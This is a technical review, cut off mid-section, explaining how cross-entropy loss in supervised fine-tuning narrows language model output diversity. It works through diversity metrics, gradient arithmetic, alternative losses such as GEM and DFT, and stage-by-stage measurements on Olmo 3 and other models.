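# Cross-entropy loss in supervised fine-tuning of language models: its effect on diversity and the proposed alternatives

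## Fine-tuning with cross-entropy and ways to measure diversity

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on prompts paired with example answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Developers nearly always do this by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the words of the example answer. Some critics argue that cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of words that are already likely, so that a fine-tuned model gives much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Others argue that it pushes too hard to raise the probability of unlikely words. These criticisms call for nearly opposite remedies, and each has led to its own family of replacement losses.

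### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the prompt is a request for a hot drink and the vocabulary contains only "coffee", "tea" and "cocoa", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software writes text by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it and running the network again.

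Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to make the actual next token more probable throughout a huge body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the result as a predictor and not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are a common kind of text. SFT keeps the next-token prediction task but changes the data to prompts with good answers. In the fine-tuning literature, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under discussion.

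SFT is rarely the last step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first applied SFT, then trained a reward model on human preferences between answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise that reward. Many newer recipes keep this order but use different methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model family Olmo 3 through SFT, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The later stages start from whatever range of answers SFT has left.

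### The loss on one token and on a whole answer

For one token, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated token, the one that comes next in the example answer. In the hot-drink case, the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41, if the demonstrated token is "tea". It is 0.41 for "coffee" and 2.41 for "cocoa". The loss is zero only when the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

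Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write cross-entropy more generally as −Σ q(y) ln p(y), where q is a target distribution over the whole vocabulary. In ordinary SFT the target is "one-hot", meaning that it puts all its probability on the demonstrated token, so only that token's term remains in the sum. If the demonstrated token is "tea", the target probability is zero for "coffee" and for gibberish alike.

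The loss for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' losses, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. These sum to 2.30, which is −ln of the complete answer's probability, 0.1. The prompt's tokens normally don't count toward the loss. The probability of a complete answer shrinks quickly with length. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003, so even a confident model can leave a lot of probability for other answers.

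### Entropy, temperature and the two KL divergences

The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, measures how widely it is spread. It is 0.83 for the hot drinks. It would be zero if one drink were certain, and would reach its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10, if all three were equally likely. Temperature changes the spread at sampling time, without training, by dividing the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "coffee" rises to 0.87 and the entropy falls to 0.44. At temperature 2, the probability falls to 0.51 and the entropy rises to 1.02. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which amounts to temperature 0.

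Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and its value depends on their order. With data distribution p and model f, the forward divergence is Σ p ln(p/f) and the reverse divergence is Σ f ln(f/p). Suppose people answer "coffee" half the time and "tea" half the time, while a model gives "coffee" probability 0.98 and "tea" 0.02. The forward divergence is 1.27 and the reverse is 0.60. If the model drops "tea" altogether, the forward divergence becomes infinite, but the reverse rises only to 0.69. Forward KL therefore penalizes a model for missing something in the data, while reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one good option. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these behaviors mode covering and mode seeking.

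Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the forward KL divergence. Training cannot change the data's entropy, so minimising cross-entropy means minimising forward KL, which favours covering all the answers in the data. But a fine-tuning set often has only one answer for a given prompt, and the loss on that prompt is then lowest when the model gives that answer probability 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue on similar grounds that cross-entropy suits pretraining, where data are abundant, much better than SFT, where they are scarce. Examples with similar prompts but different answers can still teach a model some variety, so how much fine-tuning narrows its outputs has to be measured.

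### What variety is good for

Users often want more than one answer to choose from. Chat interfaces have a button for regenerating an answer, as Li and colleagues point out, but it is of little use if the second answer repeats the first.

The benefit of diversity is easier to measure in repeated sampling. Where a program can check answers, as unit tests check code, a developer can draw many attempts and keep one that passes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Monkeys*, using the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. If all 250 attempts at each issue had repeated the same mistake, the extra sampling would not have helped. Reinforcement learning also depends on sampling, because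 it strengthens good answers that the model itself produces and has nothing to strengthen if there are none. Whether more diverse fine-tuned models end up better after reinforcement learning is a separate question.

Variety is not always valuable, since some of a base model's variety is just different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compute diversity among the correct answers alone.

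### Measures of diversity and what they miss

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. They can differ in wording, meaning or method, and no single measure captures all three.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) defined Self-BLEU in *Texygen* to measure how similar the wording is across a set of generated texts. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Each generated text is scored against the others in its set, and the results are averaged. A higher Self-BLEU means less diversity. Papers often reverse the scale. Li and colleagues, for example, report 100 minus Self-BLEU, so a higher score means more diversity.

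This measure can mistake paraphrase for diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a walk in the park. One set has some variety of content, including a couple who leave the dog behind. The other says nearly the same thing four times with the phrases in a different order. Self-BLEU, inverted so that higher means more diverse, gives the reordered set 0.593 and the varied set 0.486. The same error can reverse a conclusion about training. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning version, while diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

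Embedding-based measures are meant to capture differences in meaning. A second network maps each answer to a vector, and the measure averages the distance between the vectors over all pairs of answers. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested such measures on sets of replies from crowd workers. They told the workers to vary the content either a lot or a little, and to vary the wording in both cases. Measures based on word sequences did poorly at telling the two kinds of set apart, neural similarity models did better, and human judges did much better than either. Tevet and Berant also found that raising the temperature mostly changes the form of answers and not their content, so it may not be an adequate substitute for diversity in the model.

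Even better embedding models still don't match human judgments of similarity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had three people rate each of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.606. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.140 with the ratings of similarity in form, too weak to distinguish from chance, because embeddings largely ignore length, headings and bullet lists. Two answers to the same prompt also share a topic, which alone raises their embedding similarity. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, although raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

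A more direct approach is to count the answers that differ in ways a user would care about. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as distinct only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. The benchmark samples ten answers to a prompt and sorts them into groups one at a time, using the classifier to compare each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The score is the number of groups.

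Counting distinct answers comes closest to measuring variety in the ordinary sense, but the classifier that compares answers is wrong about roughly one pair in five, and the count doesn't measure quality. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, while Gemma-2-2B averaged 5.66. But on the benchmark's companion score, which credits only new answers and weights them by quality, Llama got 2.81 and Gemma 4.63.

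Token entropy is computed from the model's own probabilities rather than from sampled answers. Li and colleagues compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and average over held-out test examples. This measure is exact and takes little compute, but it counts spread over nonsense the same as spread over good alternatives. When Li and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the cross-entropy loss, the model began to insert stray foreign fragments and bits of code into its sentences. The average can also hide variety. If a model chooses between two unrelated stories with even odds at the first token and then writes 99 tokens with near certainty, its mean entropy is about 0.007 nats, yet half of all pairs of samples have nothing in common.

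Finally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 per attempt, its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 0.81. Averaged over problems, pass@k reflects diversity. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@1 of 0.5, as does a model that always solves the first and never the second. At k = 16, the first model's average is almost 1, while the second's is still 0.5. Higher accuracy can also raise pass@k, so Klypa and Cherednichenko report the average success rate alongside it. If pass@k rises while the average success rate stays flat, the model has found answers to problems it used to miss.

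Putting a measured success rate into the formula above underestimates pass@k on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample draws that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in four samples and k = 2, their estimate is 0.50, while the formula above gives 0.44.

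Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker. One of Chen and colleagues' code models solved 37.7% of their problems with a single sample and 77.5% when unit tests were used to pick from 100. Without the tests, picking the sample with the highest average log-probability solved 44.5%. On easy problems, pass@k scores can be too close to the maximum to separate models. Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo 3 model scored between 94% and 97% at pass@16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although the base model got 56% right per attempt and the reasoning model 93%. The best temperature also depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred, so a test that fixes one temperature for every model and every k may favour one training method for reasons that have little to do with the loss.

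## How cross-entropy changes a model's next-token probabilities

At each step of fine-tuning, the software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights affect the next-token probabilities only through the logits, so the gradient with respect to the logits shows which tokens an example favours, and how strongly.

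### The gradient on the logits

Let y be the demonstrated token. Putting the softmax formula into −ln p(y) gives

L = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term contains only the demonstrated token's logit, and its derivative is −1. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p(k), the model's probability for token k. Adding the two gives

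∂L/∂z_y = p(y) − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p(k) for every other token k

A gradient descent step with learning rate η raises the demonstrated token's logit by η(1 − p(y)) and lowers every other token's logit by η times that token's probability. The decreases add up to the increase because the probabilities sum to 1. Although the loss has no upper limit, one step never raises the demonstrated token's logit by more than η.

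Li and colleagues work through a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the demonstrated token. With η = 1, the logits change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. This amounts to three transfers into the third token, each as large as the probability of the token it comes from:

(−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1) = 0.4 × (−1, 0, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, −1, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1, −1)

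(The published equation has a misprint in the first vector, which sends the first token's share to the fourth token.)

Applying the softmax to the new logits gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. The most likely alternative has lost about a third of its probability, while the least likely has lost only about an eighth.

The same arithmetic applies to whole answers. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) gives every candidate answer a score and applies a softmax over the candidates. A training step on one reference answer then lowers the score of every other valid answer by the learning rate times that other answer's probability. Both calculations assume that each logit or score can change independently. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so a step on one example also changes the answers to similar prompts.

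### Two criticisms of the update

Li and colleagues object first that cross-entropy lowers the logit of every alternative to the training token, however well the alternative fits. A training step on "I like coffee" also lowers the logit of "tea", which would have made an equally good sentence. The largest reductions go to the alternatives that pretraining made most plausible. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.24 and a stray fragment 0.0001, the logit of "tea" falls 2,400 times as far.

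Their second objection is that the push shrinks as the demonstrated token gains probability but reaches zero only when that probability is 1. In the four-token example, the third token is already the most probable after one step, so greedy decoding would produce it. Further steps of the same size raise its probability to 0.63, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.84. After ten steps it is 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for the other three tokens combined.

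A cross-entropy step can raise or lower the entropy of the distribution. In this example, entropy barely changes after one step, from 1.28 to 1.26, but falls to 0.36 by the tenth. If a model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.98 and "tea" 0.02, training on an example with "tea" increases the entropy until the two are equally likely. Variety is lost when training keeps raising the probability of a token that is already the most likely. Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), the replacement loss that Li and colleagues propose, takes probability mainly from the demonstrated token's most likely competitors and makes weaker updates once the demonstrated token is the most likely.

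Label smoothing, an older remedy, takes a small share of the target probability, say 0.1, and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, so training stops raising the demonstrated token's probability at about 0.9. But a valid alternative such as "tea" gets the same target as gibberish. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that target is less than one in a million. As *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) points out, smoothing still leaves one preferred token per example and penalizes valid alternatives only a little less.

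### Why cross-entropy can preserve diversity

The standard defence of cross-entropy comes from the theory of scoring rules, which grade a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. In symbols, if S(p, i) is the score for forecasting p when outcome i occurs, and outcomes follow the distribution q, then the expected score is highest only at p = q. The logarithmic score, ln p(i), is strictly proper, and cross-entropy is its negative.

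The cross-entropy gradient pushes a model's next-token probabilities toward the token frequencies in the training data. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation* gives the example of two training translations of the German "Ich fange an", "I will begin" and "I will start". If the model gives "begin" probability p, the first translation pushes the logit of "begin" up by 1 − p and the second pushes it down by p. The average push is 0.5 − p, which is zero when p is 0.5. In general, the average push on the logit of token k is q(k) − p(k), where q(k) is the token's frequency in the data and p(k) is the model's probability for it, so the pushes cancel exactly when the probabilities match the frequencies. With enough data, cross-entropy therefore penalizes a model for being less varied than the people who wrote the examples, as its link with forward KL divergence also implies.

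The argument extends to whole answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so if every next-token distribution is right, the distribution over answers is right too.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* why language models use the logarithmic score. This score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. It is the only proper scoring rule that is local, apart from versions that rescale it or add a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Any other proper rule would require the probabilities of other possible outcomes, and there are far too many possible answers of even modest length to compute them all.

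Strictly proper scoring rules other than cross-entropy can be computed for single tokens, because the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Shao and colleagues trained models with two of them, the Brier score, which is 2p(i) − Σ p(j)² for a demonstrated token i, and the spherical score, which divides p(i) by the length of the probability vector. Changing only the loss improved the models' output substantially, including for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Wanting a strictly proper rule is therefore not enough reason to choose cross-entropy, and the choice affects training. For example, as a demonstrated token's probability approaches zero, the Brier score's push on its logit also fades to zero, whereas cross-entropy's push is strongest there.

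### How fine-tuning departs from that case

The guarantee applies to the distribution of the training examples, and fine-tuning sets often have just one answer per prompt. If "I will start" isn't in the data, nothing opposes the push towards "begin". Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the one-hot target as an assumption that each demonstrated token is the only correct one. Often the token belongs to just one of several possible phrasings or lines of reasoning.

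Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, make the same point about whole answers. Each training example is one sample from the answers an expert might write, so even a correct answer can be rare. If an expert would be equally likely to choose any of ten answers, the model should give the one in the data a probability of 0.1. When the model reaches that value, cross-entropy still pushes the probability up with 90% of its maximum force, and every further step on that example moves the model away from the expert's distribution.

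Pretraining text also shows only one continuation of almost any long passage, yet pretrained models produce varied text. The difference comes from the amount of data and how often training repeats it. A network can't memorize most of its pretraining corpus, so it lowers its loss mainly by learning what tends to follow similar passages, and the updates from those passages balance one another. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to memorize. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 61,135 examples and went through them three times. The second and third passes pushed the model further towards the same answers without adding information about how often people give other ones.

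Li and colleagues describe this as a difference in how well the training loss predicts the loss on new text. In pretraining the two losses stay close, so minimising one minimises the other. In SFT they can diverge, so the developer needs to restrain training in some way. *TMS* (2026) notes that a single reference answer encourages the model to concentrate probability, but that SFT does not always collapse onto one answer.

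The model's starting point also matters. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classical arguments for the loss, including the one from proper scoring rules, assume training from scratch on simple classification tasks. SFT starts from a model that can already predict plausible next tokens. It also often uses long worked solutions in which only the final answer counts and the intermediate steps may be noisy.

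Wang, Bi and colleagues (*LP-SFT*, 2026) looked for such knowledge in the next-token distributions of three models, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They kept the 30 most probable tokens at each position and estimated the effective number of options in two ways. The first exponentiates the entropy, so three equally likely tokens count as 3. The second, 1/Σp², gives more weight to the most probable tokens. The two estimates are equal only if the options are equally likely. For the hot drinks example in the previous section, they are 2.3 and 2.0.

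Where the two estimates nearly agreed, their values clustered around whole numbers such as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, which means the models often gave a few continuations almost equal probability. Small sets of such continuations usually reflected a real choice of wording or logic. Many of the sets of ten were the digits 0 to 9, in places such as dates and random identifiers. When a training example contains one continuation from a set, cross-entropy lowers the probability of all the others.

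This supports the claim that there is diversity to lose, but it doesn't show that SFT destroys it. The instruction-tuned models generally had more positions with one to five balanced options than their base versions, and this pattern weakened or reversed only for larger sets. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of cross-entropy from that of any other changes the developers made between the two versions.

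Klypa and Cherednichenko distinguish two ways fine-tuning can reduce variety. The model may neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, or it may forget alternatives learned in pretraining. A larger and more varied dataset would directly help with the first problem. The second can happen even if the model fits the new data perfectly, because that data may not include the old alternatives.

### Opposite complaints about the same loss

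Critics of cross-entropy disagree about which tokens it pushes too hard. In the GEM paper, Li and colleagues object that it keeps pushing on tokens that are already likely. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to its push on demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They rewrite SFT as a form of reinforcement learning and conclude that a low probability makes the gradient excessively large, so that training becomes unstable and the model fits rare examples at the expense of general ability. The push on a logit has a fixed maximum, so the imbalance is relative. A demonstrated token with probability 0.01 gets 99 times the push of one with probability 0.99.

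A token's weight is the factor by which a loss multiplies that token's cross-entropy gradient. For any loss f(p) that depends only on the demonstrated token's probability p, the weight is −p f′(p), and the negative gradient with respect to that token's logit is the weight times 1 − p. For cross-entropy, f(p) = −ln p and f′(p) = −1/p, so the weight is always 1.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), sets the weight to p, which gives the same gradient as the loss −p. Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, which reduces the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well. Wu and colleagues describe DFT as the inverse of focal loss. They argue that underfitting used to be the main problem in machine learning, whereas overfitting and memorization are bigger problems for large language models.

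The table gives the push on the demonstrated logit under each loss, with γ = 2 for focal loss.

| Probability of demonstrated token | Cross-entropy | DFT | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |

DFT removes almost all the gradient from unlikely tokens and barely changes the gradient from likely ones. Focal loss does the reverse. *Beyond Log Likelihood* calls a loss "prior-leaning" if most of its gradient comes from tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, and "prior-averse" if most of it comes from unlikely tokens. Cross-entropy is prior-averse by this definition, and focal loss is more so.

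Both complaints can be true of the same training run, because likely tokens each get a small push but there are many of them. *Beyond Log Likelihood* reports that base models gave the tokens in one set of worked mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8 before fine-tuning. In an answer with nine tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.1, cross-entropy gives the nine likely tokens a combined push of 0.90 and the unlikely token the same. Any reweighting that reduces one side's share of the total push increases the other's. DFT gives 0.81 to the nine and 0.09 to the one, while focal loss gives 0.03 to the nine and 1.10 to the one.

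Whether to reduce the weight of likely or unlikely tokens depends on why a token is unlikely, and its probability alone isn't enough to determine the reason. Xie and colleagues observe that a low probability may mean that the demonstrated token is a doubtful or arbitrary choice, or that the model lacks the knowledge the example should teach. Sabbaghi and colleagues warn that reducing the weight of unlikely tokens often suppresses new behaviour that the model has yet to learn.

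Weighting tokens can't resolve the objection about "tea" either, because a weight multiplies every entry of the update by the same number. In the four-token example, DFT's weight of 0.2 makes the changes −0.08, −0.06, +0.16 and −0.02. The update is smaller, but the decrease is split among the alternatives in the same proportions. To treat good alternatives differently from bad ones, a loss must change the entries individually, as GEM does.

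Neither reweighted loss is a proper scoring rule, so minimizing it doesn't generally make the model's probabilities match the data. Suppose that in a large dataset, 60% of translators write "begin" and 40% write "start". Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.60. Focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.54, which is more even than the data. DFT has the same gradient as the loss −p, which is lowest when the model gives "begin" a probability of 1 and never writes "start". If the data contain only "begin", all three losses are lowest at a probability of 1, and the choice between them affects only how quickly each token's probability approaches 1 before training stops.

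## How much diversity fine-tuning removes

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity after each step of training, from pretraining through SFT to training on a reward. They started from a familiar complaint about chat models, noting that ChatGPT seemed unable to produce more than a handful of jokes. They distinguished the spread of next-token probabilities from the variety of complete answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. According to Klypa and Cherednichenko, this early work mostly covered smaller models from one family, Pythia, so it was unclear whether larger models behave the same way.

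### Six models before and after fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using cross-entropy on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with example answers. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights and trains only small added matrices. They then sampled several answers to each prompt in two test sets, one of stories to continue and one of short prompts with specific instructions. They report Self-BLEU without reversing it, so a higher score means less diversity. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency.

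| Model | Stories, Self-BLEU | Stories, quality | Small prompts, Self-BLEU | Small prompts, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 4.7 | 12.2 → 44.5 | 3.5 → 4.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 → 22.3 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 31.5 → 44.9 | 3.8 → 4.1 |
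| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 → 24.8 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 17.6 → 46.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |

Diversity fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and quality rose in all twelve. For Mistral-12B, Self-BLEU doubled on the stories and more than tripled on the small prompts.

The exception is Qwen-3-8B on the stories. Its developers had already post-trained it, and Klypa and Cherednichenko found that it kept generating step-by-step reasoning even without an instruction template. They attribute the unusual result to this earlier training and recommend testing SFT on models that have had only pretraining. The scores fit their explanation, since Qwen's stories before fine-tuning were already as repetitive as the other models' were afterwards, and their quality was poor.

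The six models also had similar Self-BLEU scores after fine-tuning. On the stories, their scores ranged from 9.3 to 24.9 before fine-tuning and from 22.3 to 24.8 afterwards. On the small prompts, five of the six finished between 44.5 and 46.6. This suggests that the shared training recipe, including the Alpaca answers, determined the final scores more than the starting model did.

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard SFT inherently reduces diversity. Their before-and-after comparison supports this for their fine-tuning setup, but it can't show that cross-entropy is the cause, because fine-tuning also introduced new data and taught each model to follow instructions. The models' lower quality scores before fine-tuning indicate that some of their original variety was bad writing. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers need to train the same model on the same data with different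 losses.

### Diversity after each stage of training

Comparing only a base model with a finished one doesn't show whether diversity was lost during SFT or at a later stage. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, code, mathematics and story writing, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

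The versions belong to three lines of development. The "Think" line was trained in SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. On average, it kept 38% of the base model's diversity after SFT, 34% after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 38% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the reduction therefore happened during SFT.

The "Instruct" line's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. It used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning traces, and raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Diversity then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning, so the largest fall in the line's own training came at DPO.

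Ordinary SFT therefore reduced diversity in one case and partly restored it in another. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data probably explain the recovery, although they note that retraining an already narrowed model may also have an effect. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so comparing the released versions can't separate the two explanations.

The third line, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity but improved much less than the other two lines. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems per attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. A language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of the finished Think and Instruct models more than 97% of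 the time. RL-Zero may have kept more diversity partly because training changed it so little.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might steer every sample to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the models answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on a set of geometry problems. The answers became no more diverse on most tasks, though stories became slightly more varied. Most of the narrowing was therefore in the trained weights rather than the reasoning format.

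Studies of earlier OLMo models also found that several stages reduce diversity. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) generated 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts and found that DPO reduced diversity the most in both OLMo and OLMo 2. They also found that the same instruction-tuned model usually produced less diverse stories with a chat template than with a plain text-completion prompt. A study that uses plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the fine-tuned one will therefore include this effect in its estimate of the diversity lost to training.

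*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how hard each new answer is for a language model to predict from the earlier ones. By this measure, OLMo-2-7B became less diverse at each stage of post-training, first SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. SFT reduces diversity across several model families, but its share of the total reduction depends on the data and on the training stages that follow.

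### Meaning, wording and wrong answers

Olmo 3's answers lost much more diversity in meaning than in wording. The average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues also measured the Vendi score, which converts the similarities among a set of answers into an effective number of different answers. It fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of 16. Their measure of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose.

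Other studies found that wording narrows too. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured a sharp rise in Self-BLEU, and *I've Seen How This Goes* reports that lexical and semantic diversity both fell on prompts where answer lengths were matched across training stages.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks where answers could be checked automatically, they compared diversity among all 16 answers with diversity among the correct ones. If diversity falls by 0.10 among all the answers and by 0.06 among the correct ones, they count 60% of the fall as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to removing errors.

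The split varied widely by task. Genuine narrowing accounted for 83% of the fall on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as those on format, and for 57% to 64% on mathematics. On the programming benchmarks, it accounted for 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, so most of the variety lost there consisted of programs that didn't work.

These percentages are rough. The second measurement includes only problems that the model solves at least twice in 16 attempts, so a weaker model may be measured on fewer and easier problems. General-purpose text embeddings may also miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs directly, the Think model's solutions to HumanEval problems looked very similar, which suggests a larger loss of diversity than the embedding figure of under 10%.

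Diversity among correct answers is useful in majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model with a Think model whose reasoning was switched off. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15% from majority voting, compared with 7% for the Think model. The two models were trained differently, so diversity may not be the only cause of the larger gain.

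Story writing has no wrong answers to remove, yet the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both finished lines. The judge still strongly preferred the new stories to the old ones. Users therefore get better stories from this training, but those who want several to choose from get less variety.

### Narrowing beyond what accuracy requires

Board games make it possible to calculate how much variety a model must give up to play well. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe and three variants on larger or differently shaped boards. A solver found every optimal move in each position. The researchers then sampled eight moves from the model in each of 200 positions per game and recorded how often it chose an optimal move and the entropy of its choices.

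A model that plays better has to stop choosing bad moves, which lowers its entropy. But it doesn't have to prefer one optimal move to another. Sha and colleagues therefore calculate the highest entropy that is possible at a given accuracy. If a position has n legal moves, of which k are optimal, and the model chooses an optimal one with probability p, the ceiling is

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

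where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice between playing well and playing badly. The other two terms assume that the model spreads its choices evenly over the optimal moves and evenly over the rest. The logarithms are to base 2, so the units are bits.

Suppose there are six legal moves and three are optimal. Random play has an entropy of 2.58 bits. At 90% accuracy, the highest possible entropy is 2.05 bits, so reaching that accuracy removes at least 0.53 bits. A model that plays one optimal move 90% of the time and one bad move 10% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. It has lost another 1.58 bits with no gain in accuracy.

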